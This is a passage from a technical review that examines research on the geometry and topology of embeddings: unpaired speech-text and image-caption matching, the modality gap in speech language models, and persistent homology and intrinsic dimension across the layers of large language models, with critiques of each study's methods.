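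Many of the wrong answers are close in meaning to the right word. For a recording of "beautiful", the map ranks "lovely", "pretty" and "gorgeous" ahead of the right word. Accuracy rises from 23.7 to 43.2 percent when synonyms count as correct, and Chung and colleagues take this as evidence that the system learns meanings.

Chen (2022), in *Homophone Reveals the Truth*, questions the released Speech2Vec vectors. Speech2Vec receives only the sound of a word, so homophones such as "ate" and "eight" should have similar vectors. Yet in the released 50-dimensional vectors, 307 pairs of homophones had an average cosine similarity of 0.33, lower than the 0.39 for random pairs. In Chen's reproduction of the model, the averages were 0.95 for homophones and 0.77 for random pairs. The reproduced vectors also captured little about meaning. Their correlation with one standard set of human similarity ratings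 was 0.08, more than 0.5 below the published figure.

Chen suspects that a model trained on text produced the released vectors, which may not be the ones used in the alignment experiments. If the vectors in those experiments also came from such a model, the experiments matched two embeddings of written text, which is a much easier task. The speech result needs an independent reproduction before it can count as strong evidence.

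### Matching images with captions

There is better evidence that unpaired matching can work across different kinds of data. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (Schnaus, Dagès et al., 2026) matched images with captions using seven vision models and three language models, all trained independently. The method groups each set of embeddings into 30 clusters and searches for the pairing of clusters that gives the highest CKA. It repeats this on 30 random samples and combines the results into a rough first match. It then alternates between matching individual items and refitting a rotation between the two sets.

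Schnaus and colleagues checked the method's pairings against the true captions. On average, the true match was 15.4 percent of the way down the ranked list, compared with 50 percent by chance. In a list of 10,000 captions, that is about 1,540th place. With CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image-caption pairs, it would be about 6th. Matching by shape alone therefore narrows down the captions but rarely finds the right one. Matches were better between models with more similar geometry, as measured by scores such as CKA.

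The result also depends on the method. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) conjectures that a program can learn to translate between text encoders that share a training objective, without any paired examples. When Schnaus and colleagues applied the paper's method to images and captions, the results were generally close to chance.

### Persistence diagrams of audio and text

In *Comparison of Word Embeddings of Unaligned Audio and Text Data*, Yessenbayev and Kozhirbayev (2022) assume that phonemes, the distinct sounds of a language, have similar frequencies and contexts in its recordings and texts. They use variational autoencoders to map audio and text into two separate spaces, then analyse the topology of both with persistent homology.

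A variational autoencoder has two networks. The encoder turns an input into a small region of a vector space, described by a centre and a spread. The decoder tries to rebuild the input from a point drawn at random from that region. Training rewards accurate rebuilding but penalises regions that differ from a standard Gaussian centred on the origin.

Yessenbayev and Kozhirbayev report that their results support the idea that the two spaces are similar. They call the work preliminary and say further research is needed to map the spaces correctly and to find out whether including topological information in training helps. Kozhirbayev, Islamgozhayev and colleagues also call their 2023 follow-up on Kazakh preliminary in its title, *Preliminary Tasks of Word Embeddings Comparison of Unaligned Audio and Text Data*.

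The autoencoder makes a similarity between the spaces hard to interpret, because its training penalty pushes every dataset towards the same Gaussian cloud. Two spaces could therefore have similar diagrams even if the data had nothing in common. Comparing the audio with text in an unrelated language would show how much of the similarity depends on a shared language. Uchendu and Le's survey describes this work as comparing "semantic alignment", but the work starts from an assumption about sounds, and two spaces could reflect the same patterns of sounds without representing the same word meanings.

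### Sentences and their translations

*Unsupervised Geometric and Topological Approaches for Cross-Lingual Sentence Representation and Comparison* (Meirom and Bobrowski, 2022) applies the idea to single sentences. It treats a sentence as a cloud of static word vectors and makes a table of the distances between them. In "The dog stood on the floor and the cat sat on the mat", "dog" is close to "cat" and "stood" is close to "sat". The table for the Spanish translation has the same pattern.

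The first test of the tables used 1,000 artificial English sentences, each made of 20 random words, and their word-by-word Italian translations. Comparing the tables entry by entry picked the right translation out of 1,000 for 94 percent of the sentences. This is good evidence that distances between words carry over from one language to another. But the test involves no topology. It also relies on the words being in the same order in both languages to match each row of one table with the same row of the other, and a persistence diagram doesn't record that pairing.

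Real translations differ in length and word order, so Meirom and Bobrowski also compare persistence diagrams. They label each bar with the positions of the two words whose connection ends it, which restores some information about word order. The main test was to find the translations of 2,000 United Nations sentences among 20,000 candidates. Vecmap, an existing method that aligns word vectors without a dictionary, first chose the ten best candidates for each sentence. The researchers then re-ranked these ten by combining Vecmap's score with the distance between diagrams. The table gives the share of sentences whose correct translation ranked first.

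| Direction | Vecmap alone | With H0 and H1 diagrams |
|---|---|---|
| English to Spanish | 45.4% | 53.6% |
| Spanish to English | 56.2% | 60.7% |
| English to Russian | 36.3% | 40.6% |
| Russian to English | 45.1% | 51.5% |

The diagrams help in all four directions, but sentence length could account for part of the gain. Vecmap's score compares the average word vectors of two sentences, which don't show how many words each sentence has. The number of H0 bars in a diagram does reflect sentence length, and long sentences tend to have long translations. Re-ranking the ten candidates by word count alone would show how much the topology adds. Another method that Meirom and Bobrowski tried stretches the two distance tables to the same size, which removes the difference in length. It lowered the English-to-Spanish figure to 39.4 percent but slightly raised the English-to-Russian one.

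The last test compares the similarity of the diagrams with human ratings of 1,000 machine translations for each of two language pairs. The correlation was 0.20 for English to German and 0.19 for Sinhala to English. Correlations this large would rarely occur by chance, but they account for only about 4 percent of the variation in the ratings. A system trained on rated translations reached correlations of 0.55 and 0.68. Length is a possible explanation here too, since a translation that leaves out words will have fewer bars and probably a lower rating.

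### An English–French test without mismatched pairs

Uchendu and Le ran a small translation test for their survey. They took 500 pairs of English and French texts, encoded the English with an English model and the French with a multilingual one, and normalised the vectors. The average Euclidean distance between a text and its translation was 1.412, with a standard deviation of 0.0249. The average Wasserstein distance between their persistence diagrams was 0.054. Uchendu and Le call both values relatively low and conclude that the embeddings capture the similarity between the texts.

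If the normalised vectors have length 1, as is usual, 1.412 isn't low. For two such vectors u and v at an angle θ,

‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 cos θ,

so the distance is 0 for identical vectors, 2 for opposite ones and √2, or 1.414, for perpendicular ones. A distance of 1.412 corresponds to a cosine of 0.003. The standard deviation fits this reading as well. Distances between random directions in d dimensions have a standard deviation of about 0.71/√d. With 768 coordinates, a common size for sentence encoders, that is 0.0255, very close to the reported 0.0249. By this measure, a text and its translation are no more alike than two vectors pointing in random directions.

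Separately trained models usually have unrelated coordinates, so even perfect translations would be about 1.41 apart. The Euclidean distance therefore doesn't show how well the models represent the translations until someone rotates one space to fit the other.

The Wasserstein distance doesn't have this problem, because rotation leaves a diagram unchanged. But a sentence encoder gives only one point per text, and Uchendu and Le don't explain how they obtained a diagram from it. The software may have treated the coordinates of each vector as points on a line. The lengths of the bars would then be the gaps between neighbouring values. In a vector of length 1 with 768 coordinates, these gaps typically add up to only 0.2 or 0.3, so almost any two texts would have similar diagrams.

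The test lacks mismatched pairs, whatever the procedure was. It would be easy to pair each English text with the translation of the next one and recompute the distances. If the average were again about 0.054, the figure would reflect the encoders or the method rather than the translations.

Uchendu and Le also suggest using topological similarity to evaluate multilingual models. Even comparing one diagram of each language's whole collection wouldn't be enough, because a model could attach every French vector to the wrong text without changing the French diagram.

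### Adding shape to paired training

Researchers who do have pairs can use them to fix the matching and treat similarity of shape as an additional goal. You, Kang and Jung (2026), in *Topological Alignment of Shared Vision-Language Embedding Space*, do this for CLIP, which places images and English captions in one space. An existing multilingual version trains a new text encoder to put each translated caption where CLIP puts the English original. You and colleagues add two terms to its training loss, each with a weight of 0.01:

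- The pairwise term, which the existing version already has, is the average squared difference between the vectors of translated captions and those of their originals.
- The topological term is an approximate Wasserstein distance between the H0 diagrams of the two sets of captions.
- The distance term compares the tables of distances within each set, entry by entry.

You and colleagues point out that both new terms are zero if the multilingual cloud is a rotated or shifted copy of the English one, however far each translated caption is from its original. The pairwise term is therefore essential for aligning the two clouds. Of the two new terms, only the distance term can detect that two captions have swapped places.

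Most of the improvement comes from paired training, even when measured topologically. The Wasserstein distance between the H0 diagrams of English and Korean labels falls from 34.5 in the original CLIP to 5.2 with the pairwise term alone, and to 4.2 with the two new terms added.

The effect on accuracy is small. In a test of labelling images in 13 languages, the right label was among the top ten 84.9 percent of the time with the pairwise term alone and 85.8 percent with all three terms. These figures come from a single training run. You et al. write that accuracy rose in every language except Polish, but their table shows that it fell in five, including English and Russian. There is better evidence of a real but modest benefit with only 1 percent of the training data, where the average rose from 67.9 to 69.3 percent over three runs, with gains in all 13 languages.

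It is less clear which term improved accuracy. You et al. credit the topological term, because adding it alone raised the average top-ten accuracy and adding the distance term alone did not. But according to their printed formula and list of weights, the model named after the distance term was trained with the topological term, and vice versa. The weights may just be misprinted, but if they are correct, the gain came from the distance term, which uses the pairing, and the topological term alone slightly lowered accuracy.

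## Speech and text inside speech language models

A speech language model can process the same question as a recording or as typed text, using one network for both. Researchers therefore know which recording goes with which text, whereas programs that match unpaired collections by shape have to infer the pairs. Researchers can also check whether the model gives the same answer to both versions. Several teams have measured how similar the hidden states for speech and text are, and have argued for making them more similar. But Hsu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence*, found models in which these states are very similar in the middle layers, yet the spoken and typed versions get different answers.

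### From sound to a text model

Many speech language models attach a speech encoder to an existing text model. Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Modality Gap*, used the encoder from Whisper, OpenAI's transcription program. The encoder turns a recording into a series of vectors called frames, one for each short stretch of sound. A small network called an adapter then shortens the series to a fifth of its length and gives each vector the same number of coordinates as a token embedding. The text model processes these vectors as if they were token embeddings and writes an answer.

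The modality gap is a speech model's accuracy on typed questions minus its accuracy on the same questions when spoken. Some researchers instead use the term for the separate regions that different kinds of data occupy in a shared embedding space. Xiang and colleagues trained eight speech models from four text models. On average, the speech models scored about 25 points lower on spoken questions than the original text models did on typed ones. Speech training lowered accuracy on typed questions by about 9 points, and the modality gap accounted for the other 16.

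Hsu and colleagues use two benchmarks whose answers depend only on the words, not on tone or emphasis. SpeechMMLU has multiple-choice exam questions, and VoiceBench BBH has 1,000 reasoning questions of four kinds. The table shows the accuracy of one model, Qwen2.5-Omni, in percent. The last four rows come from a run with slightly different settings.

| Questions | Text | Speech | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
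| SpeechMMLU | 73.49 | 70.24 | 3.25 |
| BBH | 72.7 | 59.9 | 12.8 |
| BBH: order of adjectives | 75.2 | 72.0 | 3.2 |
| BBH: navigation | 58.0 | 58.0 | 0.0 |
| BBH: plausible sports sentences | 64.8 | 56.8 | 8.0 |
| BBH: Web-of-lies | 89.6 | 52.0 | 37.6 |

Web-of-lies accounts for about three quarters of the BBH gap. Its questions are chains of statements such as "Ann tells the truth. Bob says Ann lies. Does Bob tell the truth?" Each question has only two possible answers, so a score of 52.0 percent is close to guessing.

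Misheard words explain little of the gap between accuracy on spoken and typed questions. When Hsu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Omni transcripts made by Whisper instead of the recordings, its BBH accuracy rose from 59.9 to 67.4 percent. In a companion study, *Entity Binding Failures in Speech LLM Reasoning* (2026), Hsu, Tian and colleagues replaced every name in the typed Web-of-lies questions with a random string, and accuracy fell by only 3.6 points. Telling the model to list the people and their claims before answering raised accuracy on the spoken questions from 52.8 to 69.2 percent for Qwen2.5-Omni and from 50.8 to 75.2 percent for Phi-4-Multimodal.

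Without that instruction, Phi-4 usually gave only an answer to spoken questions but wrote out its reasoning for typed ones. Some of the gap may therefore come from skipped reasoning rather than from a poor representation of the speech. This can't fully explain the gap, since asking Qwen2.5-Omni to think step by step added only 2.4 points. The gap tends to be larger when questions need more reasoning. *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side* (2026) reports an average gap of 3.1 percent for Qwen2.5-Omni on common benchmarks and 19.7 percent on reasoning-heavy ones.

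### Scores for frames and words

Xiang and colleagues averaged a question's hidden states over its speech frames and over its text tokens, then took the cosine between the two averages at every layer. Some of their models used LoRA, a training method that freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them. Among these models, the average cosine accounted for 75 percent of the variation in the modality gap, compared with 39 percent among fully trained models. A finer score, which averages the cosines between each token and its best-matching frame, accounted for 81 percent among the LoRA models. The best-matching frames came in nearly the same order as the words, which the models learned without being shown which frame belonged to which word.

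These correlations are the main evidence for closer alignment, but they may largely reflect how long each model had trained. Each data point is a checkpoint, a copy of a model saved during training, and as training goes on, alignment improves and the gap shrinks. For one small Qwen model, the gap fell from 33.5 points after 2,000 steps to 15.6 after 10,000.

Mousavi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ALAS*, give a different reason to care about alignment. They argue that a model with poorly aligned speech may guess from its general knowledge of language instead of using the words in the recording. Their score uses word timings from Whisper to decide which token each frame belongs to. At each layer, they standardise the cosines between a frame and all T tokens of the transcript and convert them into probabilities. If p is the probability of the right token, the frame's score is

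−log p / log T,

and the layer's score is the average over frames. With 16 tokens and p = 1/4, the score is 0.5. If every token is equally similar to the frame, p is 1/T and the score is 1, which Mousavi and colleagues use as the no-information level.

Random similarities would score a little above 1, because a confident wrong choice raises the score more than a confident right choice lowers it. With 50 tokens and similarities that follow a bell curve, the expected score is about 1.13. The paper's other control, which pairs each recording with the transcript of a different one, is a better baseline. For three of the four models tested, the mismatched transcripts scored 0.08 to 0.23 worse than the matched ones. For the fourth, SALMONN, the mismatch made no detectable difference.

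This alignment score predicted accuracy poorly. On the speech questions in the MMAU benchmark, Qwen2.5-Omni and Qwen2-Audio both had an alignment score of 0.90, but Qwen2.5-Omni answered 76 percent correctly and Qwen2-Audio 54 percent. On LibriSQA, which asks about recorded passages, SALMONN had the worst alignment (1.14) but answered 67 percent correctly, against 51 percent for Qwen2.5-Omni. Across all 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the rank correlation between alignment score and accuracy was −0.43, in the expected direction but not statistically significant.

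SALMONN compresses each third of a second of sound into one vector. Mousavi and colleagues conclude that the model's hidden states carry no signal specific to the transcript. This is hard to believe given SALMONN's accuracy on LibriSQA, and the score they use may miss information that doesn't correspond to single tokens.

### Comparing layers with CKA

Hsu and colleagues compare every speech layer with every text layer, in case speech reaches a similar state at an earlier or later layer than text does. They first pair the frames with the tokens, because a recording has many more frames than its transcript has tokens. They use dynamic time warping, which keeps both sequences in order and finds the pairing with the best overall cosine similarity. For "the cat sat", it might assign frame 1 to "the", frames 2 and 3 to "cat", and frames 4 and 5 to "sat". They then average the frames that share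 a token, so that speech and text have the same number of vectors. They find this pairing at one layer and use it for all comparisons.

They then compute linear CKA between the speech vectors X and the text vectors Y, with one row per token. An equivalent form of the formula given earlier uses the tables K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ, which contain the dot products between every two tokens:

CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ · ‖L‖),

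where ⟨K, L⟩ multiplies matching entries and adds them up. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes CKA as the cosine of the angle between the two centred tables. If each token had just one coordinate, CKA would be the square of the ordinary correlation, so a correlation of 0.5 would give a CKA of 0.25.

CKA can be high for unrelated data when there are few items and many coordinates. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, approximate the CKA of independent random data. When both sets have N items and P coordinates, the approximation reduces to P/(P + N + 1). A spoken BBH question has about 50 words, and one of the models has 4,096 coordinates per hidden state, so random data of that size would score about 0.99. The inflation is smaller for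 real hidden states, which vary mostly along far fewer directions, but its size can differ between layers and models. Murphy and colleagues recommend a corrected version of CKA along with random and shuffled controls. The correction isn't perfect because CKA has no unbiased estimator, as Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and Harvey (2026) show in *Centered Kernel Distance*.

In Qwen2.5-Omni and MiniCPM-o, CKA between speech and text is low in the early speech layers and rises in the middle ones, where each speech layer resembles several text layers about equally well. As a control, Hsu and colleagues shuffled the text positions. For both models and both benchmarks, the rise from early to middle layers was 0.09 to 0.13 larger with the correct order than with the shuffled one.

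Neighbouring tokens in any sentence tend to have similar hidden states, and shuffling destroys this pattern too. A harder test would use the text of a different question with its order intact. Hsu and colleagues come close to this by computing CKA across 100 questions, with one vector per question, and comparing right with wrong pairings. The results were mixed, and only Qwen2.5-Omni on SpeechMMLU met all three of their criteria. The middle-layer alignment passes the shuffling test, but it is less clear how much of it is specific to a question's content.

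| Model | SpeechMMLU gap | BBH gap | CKA in the middle layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 3.25 | 12.8 | clear rise |
| MiniCPM-o | 7.02 | 7.7 | clear rise |
| LLaMA-Omni | about 58.8 | about 12.1 | high across most layers |
| Qwen2-Audio | 43.07 | 2.2 | weak |

Speech and text may align late in Qwen2-Audio rather than fail to align. No text layer has a CKA above 0.07 with the middle speech layers on SpeechMMLU, or above 0.13 on BBH, which Hsu and colleagues call "Representation Failure". But at the last speech layer, CKA reaches 0.45 on SpeechMMLU and 0.66 on BBH. Mousavi and colleagues also found this model's best alignment at its last layer on two of their three benchmarks, and by their score it was as well aligned as Qwen2.5-Omni on MMAU.

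The table also shows that CKA predicts the gap poorly. LLaMA-Omni has high CKA almost everywhere and the largest gap. Qwen2-Audio has weak CKA and almost no gap on BBH, but probably because it does little better than guessing there even from text. Some gaps also depend on how the researchers scored the answers. In a separate run on 300 BBH questions, MiniCPM-o did better from speech (56.7 percent) than from text (50.0 percent) because the program that extracts the answers could not read 98 of those given from text and counted them as wrong.

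### Where the answers separate

Hsu and colleagues track the answer through Qwen2.5-Omni by taking each layer's hidden state at the end of the prompt and passing it through the model's output layer. The output layer scores every possible next token and normally receives only the last layer's hidden state. The scores show which answer the model would favour if it stopped at that layer. The answer margin is the probability of the right answer minus that of the most probable wrong one, counting only the possible answers. If "yes" is right and has probability 0.8 against 0.2 for "no", the margin is 0.6.

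They averaged the text margin minus the speech margin over the last six layers. The mean difference was +0.135 for the 233 BBH questions that the model answered correctly only from text, and −0.230 for the 107 it answered correctly only from speech. Since there are two possible answers, the right one was on average about 7 percentage points more probable from text in the first group and about 12 points more probable from speech in the second.

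The signs of these differences are expected, because Hsu and colleagues sorted the questions by which version the model answered correctly. More interestingly, the margins separate only in the late layers. But the output layer works with final hidden states, and an earlier layer may hold the answer in a form that the output layer can't decode. The margin also doesn't capture any reasoning that the model writes out before answering. When the researchers computed probabilities over the whole vocabulary instead of just the possible answers, the contrast between the two groups vanished for Web-of-lies, the task with by far the largest gap.

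The title's claim is better supported than the claim about late layers. A high CKA doesn't guarantee the same answer, because CKA depends mostly on the directions in which the vectors vary most. Whether Bob is lying might make only a small difference to the hidden states, and that difference could already be wrong in middle layers with a high CKA. Comparing the CKA for questions answered correctly from both speech and text with the CKA for questions answered correctly only from text would help to locate the error.

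*Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text* (2026) found a similar combination with a different method. It decoded the transcript and guesses about the next word from speech models' intermediate states, yet these models still had a modality gap.

### Sharpening attention

Attention weights determine how much each token contributes to the next hidden state at a given position. In the last six layers of Qwen2.5-Omni, covering 90 percent of the attention typically takes 3.74 times as many tokens for a spoken question as for a typed one. To test whether this spread matters, Hsu and colleagues raised each attention weight on the speech to the power 1/0.6 and rescaled the weights to keep their total unchanged. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4, for example, become 0.66 and 0.34.

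They had the model answer with the letter X or Y, and tried both ways of assigning the letters and both orders of explaining them. Sharpening the late layers increased the difference between the scores of X and Y in all four versions, by 0.008 to 0.033. If the model initially gives X and Y equal probability, this changes each probability by less than one percentage point. Sharpening six middle layers had a clear positive effect in only one version, and shuffling the sharpened weights had no clear positive effect in any.

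Late attention therefore affects how strongly the model prefers one letter, but the experiment doesn't show that sharper attention makes answers more accurate. For spoken questions, swapping the letters changed the underlying answer 26 or 40 percent of the time, depending on the order of the explanation. Attention was about as spread out on spoken questions the model got right as on those it got wrong, so spread-out attention wasn't clearly linked to errors.

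### Moving speech closer to text

If closer alignment improves answers, moving the speech vectors towards the text vectors should help. Hsu and colleagues tried a crude version of this on Qwen2.5-Omni by rescaling the speech states to have the same means and standard deviations as the text states. Accuracy on BBH fell from 62.3 to 46.8 percent when they rescaled the states at the input layer, and to 61.2 percent at the last layer. But the rescaling ignores which frame goes with which word, and the model had learned to use the original speech states. The result is evidence against matching overall statistics, but it doesn't rule out other kinds of alignment.

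Xiang and colleagues used the pairing. They turned selected speech vectors to point in the same direction as the vectors of the matching text tokens. When they did this to the three worst-aligned tokens of each question, accuracy changed as follows:

| Model and training | Text | Speech | Speech, directions changed | Speech, lengths changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, full | 43.58 | 33.45 | 38.52 | 37.25 |
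| Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA | 47.92 | 38.88 | 40.51 | 38.16 |
| Llama3.1-8B, full | 41.05 | 36.53 | 32.91 | 31.65 |
| Llama3.1-8B, LoRA | 53.16 | 45.75 | 49.19 | 42.86 |

Changing the directions helped three of the four models, while changing only the lengths hurt three. However, the new directions come from the correct transcript, so this gives the model information about words it may have misrecognised. In one of the corrected errors, a model had answered a question about Brittany with an answer about Britain. Supplying the right word could fix such an error whether or not closer alignment helps in general.

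In *Closing the Modality Reasoning Gap for Speech Large Language Models*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested alignment during training, when the model can adapt to it. They trained the model with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, and added a reward for having similar hidden states whether it answers from speech or text. The table gives accuracy on spoken questions as a percentage of the original model's accuracy on typed ones.

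| Reward | Phi-4-Multimodal | Qwen2.5-Omni |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 92.21 | 99.23 |
| Plus similar hidden states | 95.56 | 98.39 |
| Plus similar written responses | 99.22 | 100.01 |

Rewarding similar hidden states for speech and text helped Phi-4 and slightly hurt Qwen2.5-Omni. Rewarding similar responses worked better for both models. Wang and colleagues suggest that matching the text states at every layer leaves an already well-trained model too little freedom to process speech differently from text.

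### Topology of a speech model

Persistent homology doesn't require paired data, so it can describe a single recording. *Topological Data Analysis for Speech Processing* (Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov et al., 2022) applied it to HuBERT, a speech encoder with no text model attached. HuBERT has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, and every head computes its own attention weights between the frames of a recording.

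For each head, they set the distance between two frames to 1 minus the larger of the two attention weights between them, then averaged the lengths of the H0 bars. This average is close to 1 when a head spreads its attention thinly, because all frames are then almost 1 apart. High attention weights between frames lower it.

Some heads separate real from synthetic speech by this number alone. Tulchinskii and colleagues report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where real and synthetic recordings are misclassified at the same rate, so guessing gives 50 percent. The best head's equal error rate ranged from 0.03 percent for the speech generator that was easiest to detect to 36.5 percent for the hardest. The best head varies between generators, and choosing it requires labelled examples, so this isn't yet a general detector.

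For every pair of speakers, at least one head gave averages that differed by more than the larger of the two speakers' standard deviations. This separation is modest, because if both speakers' values followed bell curves of equal width with averages one standard deviation apart, classifying recordings by these values would still get about 31 percent wrong. No head separated male from female speakers by this much.

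Tulchinskii and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on features from all heads and layers. The table compares this classifier with the usual way of using HuBERT and with a classifier given the average embeddings from every layer.

| Task | Usual method | Embeddings from all layers | Attention and topological features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion in CREMA-D (accuracy, higher is better) | 71.0% | 76.3% | 80.2% |
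| Synthetic speech (error rate, lower is better) | 6.6% | 1.5% | 1.9% |
| Same speaker or not, VoxCeleb1 (error rate, lower is better) | 7.5% | 8.5% | 26.4% |

The emotion result was the best published at the time, but more than half of the improvement over the usual method comes from using all the layers. The rest may not come from topology, because 576 of the 864 attention features are simpler quantities, such as how asymmetric the weights are. A classifier with only the topological features would show how much they contribute. On the other two tasks, the average embeddings did better.

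In the barcode of one HuBERT attention head for the phrase "I know it", frames from the same phoneme join first, then different phonemes join, and the silences join last. Tulchinskii and colleagues saw this tendency in many recordings and concluded that the topological features correspond well to the "semantic structure" of speech. But phonemes and pauses are units of sound, not meaning. Frames from one phoneme sound alike and are next to each other in time, so a head that links similar neighbouring frames could produce this barcode even for a phrase in a language HuBERT had never processed.

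## Topology across the layers and training of large language models

A language model's hidden states change from layer to layer and over the course of training. A persistence diagram describes one layer at one moment, so it can't show whether a loop at layer 12 already existed at layer 11 or has just formed among different prompts. Several teams have therefore tracked the shape of embeddings through a model's layers, its training or its written reasoning, and most of them link that shape to the model's behaviour. Such a link is more useful if it can't be found with simpler measurements, such as vector lengths, variances or linear probes (simple classifiers trained on the hidden states). It is more convincing if the researchers tested it with an intervention.

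### Following loops from layer to layer

Zigzag persistence extends persistent homology to a sequence of point clouds. *Persistent Topological Features in Large Language Models* (Gardinazzi, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025) applies it to the layers of a model. Each point is the hidden state of a prompt's last token. At every layer, the method links each point to its k nearest neighbours and fills in a triangle wherever three points are all linked to one another. A loop's birth and death are then the layers at which it appears and disappears, rather than distances.

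Suppose k is 2 and eight prompts fall into two distant groups, ABCD and EFGH. If a group forms a square, each corner's two nearest neighbours are the adjacent corners, and the four sides make a loop. If the next layer squashes the square into a narrow diamond, the two blunt corners become neighbours, which adds the short diagonal and fills the loop with two triangles.

| Layer | A, B, C, D | E, F, G, H | Number of loops |
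|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | square | diamond | 1 |
| 2 | square | square | 2 |
| 3 | diamond | square | 1 |

The counts 1, 2, 1 would also fit one loop that lasts through all three layers and another that exists only in layer 2. To tell these cases apart, zigzag persistence places an extra complex between neighbouring layers, containing only the edges and triangles they share. The sides of ABCD are in layers 1 and 2 and in the complex between them, so it is the same loop in both layers, and it dies in layer 3. The loop EFGH is born in layer 2 and is still there in layer 3. Each loop therefore lasts two layers.

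The links depend only on which prompts are nearest, so multiplying every vector in a layer by ten doesn't change them. Uniform growth in vector length therefore can't explain the results, though uneven stretching could.

Gardinazzi and colleagues studied four models with 32 layers each: Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B. They used film-review sentences, general web text, mathematics problems and code, mostly in sets of 500 prompts with k = 4. Their main measure, inter-layer persistence, is the share of a layer's loops that also exist in another layer and in every layer between. In the example, this share is 1/2 from layer 2 to layer 1 and 0 from layer 1 to layer 3. They average the share over all the other layers, giving more weight either to near layers or to distant ones.

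In all four models, the early layers form many loops that vanish within a few layers. Loops that form in the middle layers tend to last longest. Fewer short-lived loops form after that, but many new ones appear in the last two or three layers, which may reflect the model preparing its output. Larger Llama models show the same pattern.

A layer can have tens of thousands of loops. A nearest-neighbour graph of random points would also have many, so a single loop probably means little. Together the loops mainly show how quickly prompts change neighbours. The share of each prompt's neighbours that stay the same from one layer to the next is a much simpler measure and might show the same four phases, but Gardinazzi and colleagues don't compare the two.

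### Removing layers

Gardinazzi and colleagues tested their account of the layers by removing five adjacent layers at a time and measuring accuracy on Winogrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. Removing early layers reduced accuracy almost to the level of guessing. Removing layers after the middle reduced it only slightly, except near the end of the model, where accuracy dropped again.

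They then turned inter-layer persistence into a rule for shrinking models. The rule gives most weight to nearby layers and removes every layer whose score is within 10 percent of the maximum. They compared it with two existing criteria, angular distance and Block Influence, which remove the layers that change the hidden states least. Both criteria require the number of layers to remove as an input, so the researchers used the number from the zigzag rule. With that number, the two criteria removed the same layers as each other. The table shows accuracy on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions.

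| Model | Removed by zigzag | Removed by the other criteria | Full model | After zigzag | After the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 20–27 | 21–28 | 45.7% | 37.4% | 44.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 20–28 | 20–28 | 65.1% | 53.4% | 53.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 20–29 | 19–28 | 62.4% | 53.2% | 38.2% |

The zigzag rule selects nearly the same layers as the simpler criteria. For Mistral, the whole 15-point difference comes from removing layer 29 instead of layer 19, and for Llama 2 a similar one-layer difference favours the other approach. Across six benchmarks, the zigzag rule did better in eight of the 15 comparisons where the selected layers differ and worse in seven. The rule does suggest how many layers to remove, but that number depends on the 10 percent threshold. The layers aren't really redundant, since removing nine of them lowered Llama 3's score by about 12 points.

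Intervening by deleting layers shows that late-middle layers matter less for performance on these benchmarks than early ones, but because deleting a layer removes everything it does, the result doesn't show that the loops matter.

### Where the dimension peaks

Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, measured intrinsic dimension at every layer of OPT, Llama 3, Pythia, OLMo and Mistral models, all with 32 layers and 4,096 coordinates per hidden state. Each cloud has 10,000 points, and each point is again a last-token state, here from a 20-token passage. These estimates describe whole passages, unlike estimates of the dimension around single entries in a model's token table.

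The estimator used by Cheng and colleagues compares the distance to a point's k-th nearest neighbour with the distance to its 2k-th. In d dimensions, reaching twice as many neighbours takes a radius 2^(1/d) times as large, which is a factor of 2 on a line and about 1.07 in ten dimensions. The ratio doesn't change when all vectors grow by the same factor, so such growth alone can't produce a peak in the estimate. Cheng and colleagues vary k and use a range in which the estimate is roughly stable.

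The dimension is on the order of ten, far below 4,096. In four of the models, it rises from about layer 6 or 7 and has mostly fallen again by layer 20. In OPT, the peak runs from about layer 17 to layer 23. A second, usually smaller peak appears near the end of every model. The zigzag rule removes layers starting at layer 19 or 20, which is where the first peak ends in the models that both studies include.

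Cheng and colleagues also trained small classifiers on each layer's hidden states to test for surface features, syntax and meaning. The classifiers for syntax and meaning improve from poor to fair roughly at the peak. Hidden states also become useful there for judging whether a film review is positive and for detecting toxic comments. An earlier study by Valeriani and colleagues placed the main semantic processing in the low-dimensional valley after the peak, but its evidence on language came from one model and one dataset.

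Another comparison asks whether neighbours at one layer are also neighbours elsewhere. For each passage, Cheng and colleagues find its nearest neighbour in space A and look up that neighbour's rank in space B. If the average rank is r̄ among N passages, the score is

Δ(A → B) = 2 r̄ / N.

The score is near 0 if neighbours in A are also neighbours in B. It is about 1 if their ranks in B are random, because the average rank is then N/2. The score is high when A is a peak layer and B is the first layer, so passages that are close at the peak were often far apart at the input. Between the peak layers of different models, neighbours in one tend to be neighbours in the other. The researchers also tried measuring how many neighbours two layers share, similar to the simple alternative to zigzag persistence, but couldn't interpret the results.

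Models whose dimension peaks at an earlier layer tend to predict text better. The evidence for this is weak because it comes from only five models, and OPT, the oldest of them and the only one with a late peak, may account for much of the correlation. The evidence about syntax and meaning comes from the classifiers. Measuring dimension can locate the same transition without labelled examples, but Cheng and colleagues didn't intervene to test whether a model needs the high dimension.

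### Shuffled and random text

If these patterns reflect language processing, they should change when the text stops making sense. Cheng and colleagues shuffled the tokens of each text collection before cutting it into passages, which kept the word frequencies but destroyed the sentences. The dimension then stayed low at every layer. In Pythia, whose developers released copies from throughout training, the peak was absent at the start and grew as the model learned. Because these comparisons varied the text and the training separately, together they are good evidence that the peak depends on learned processing of coherent text.

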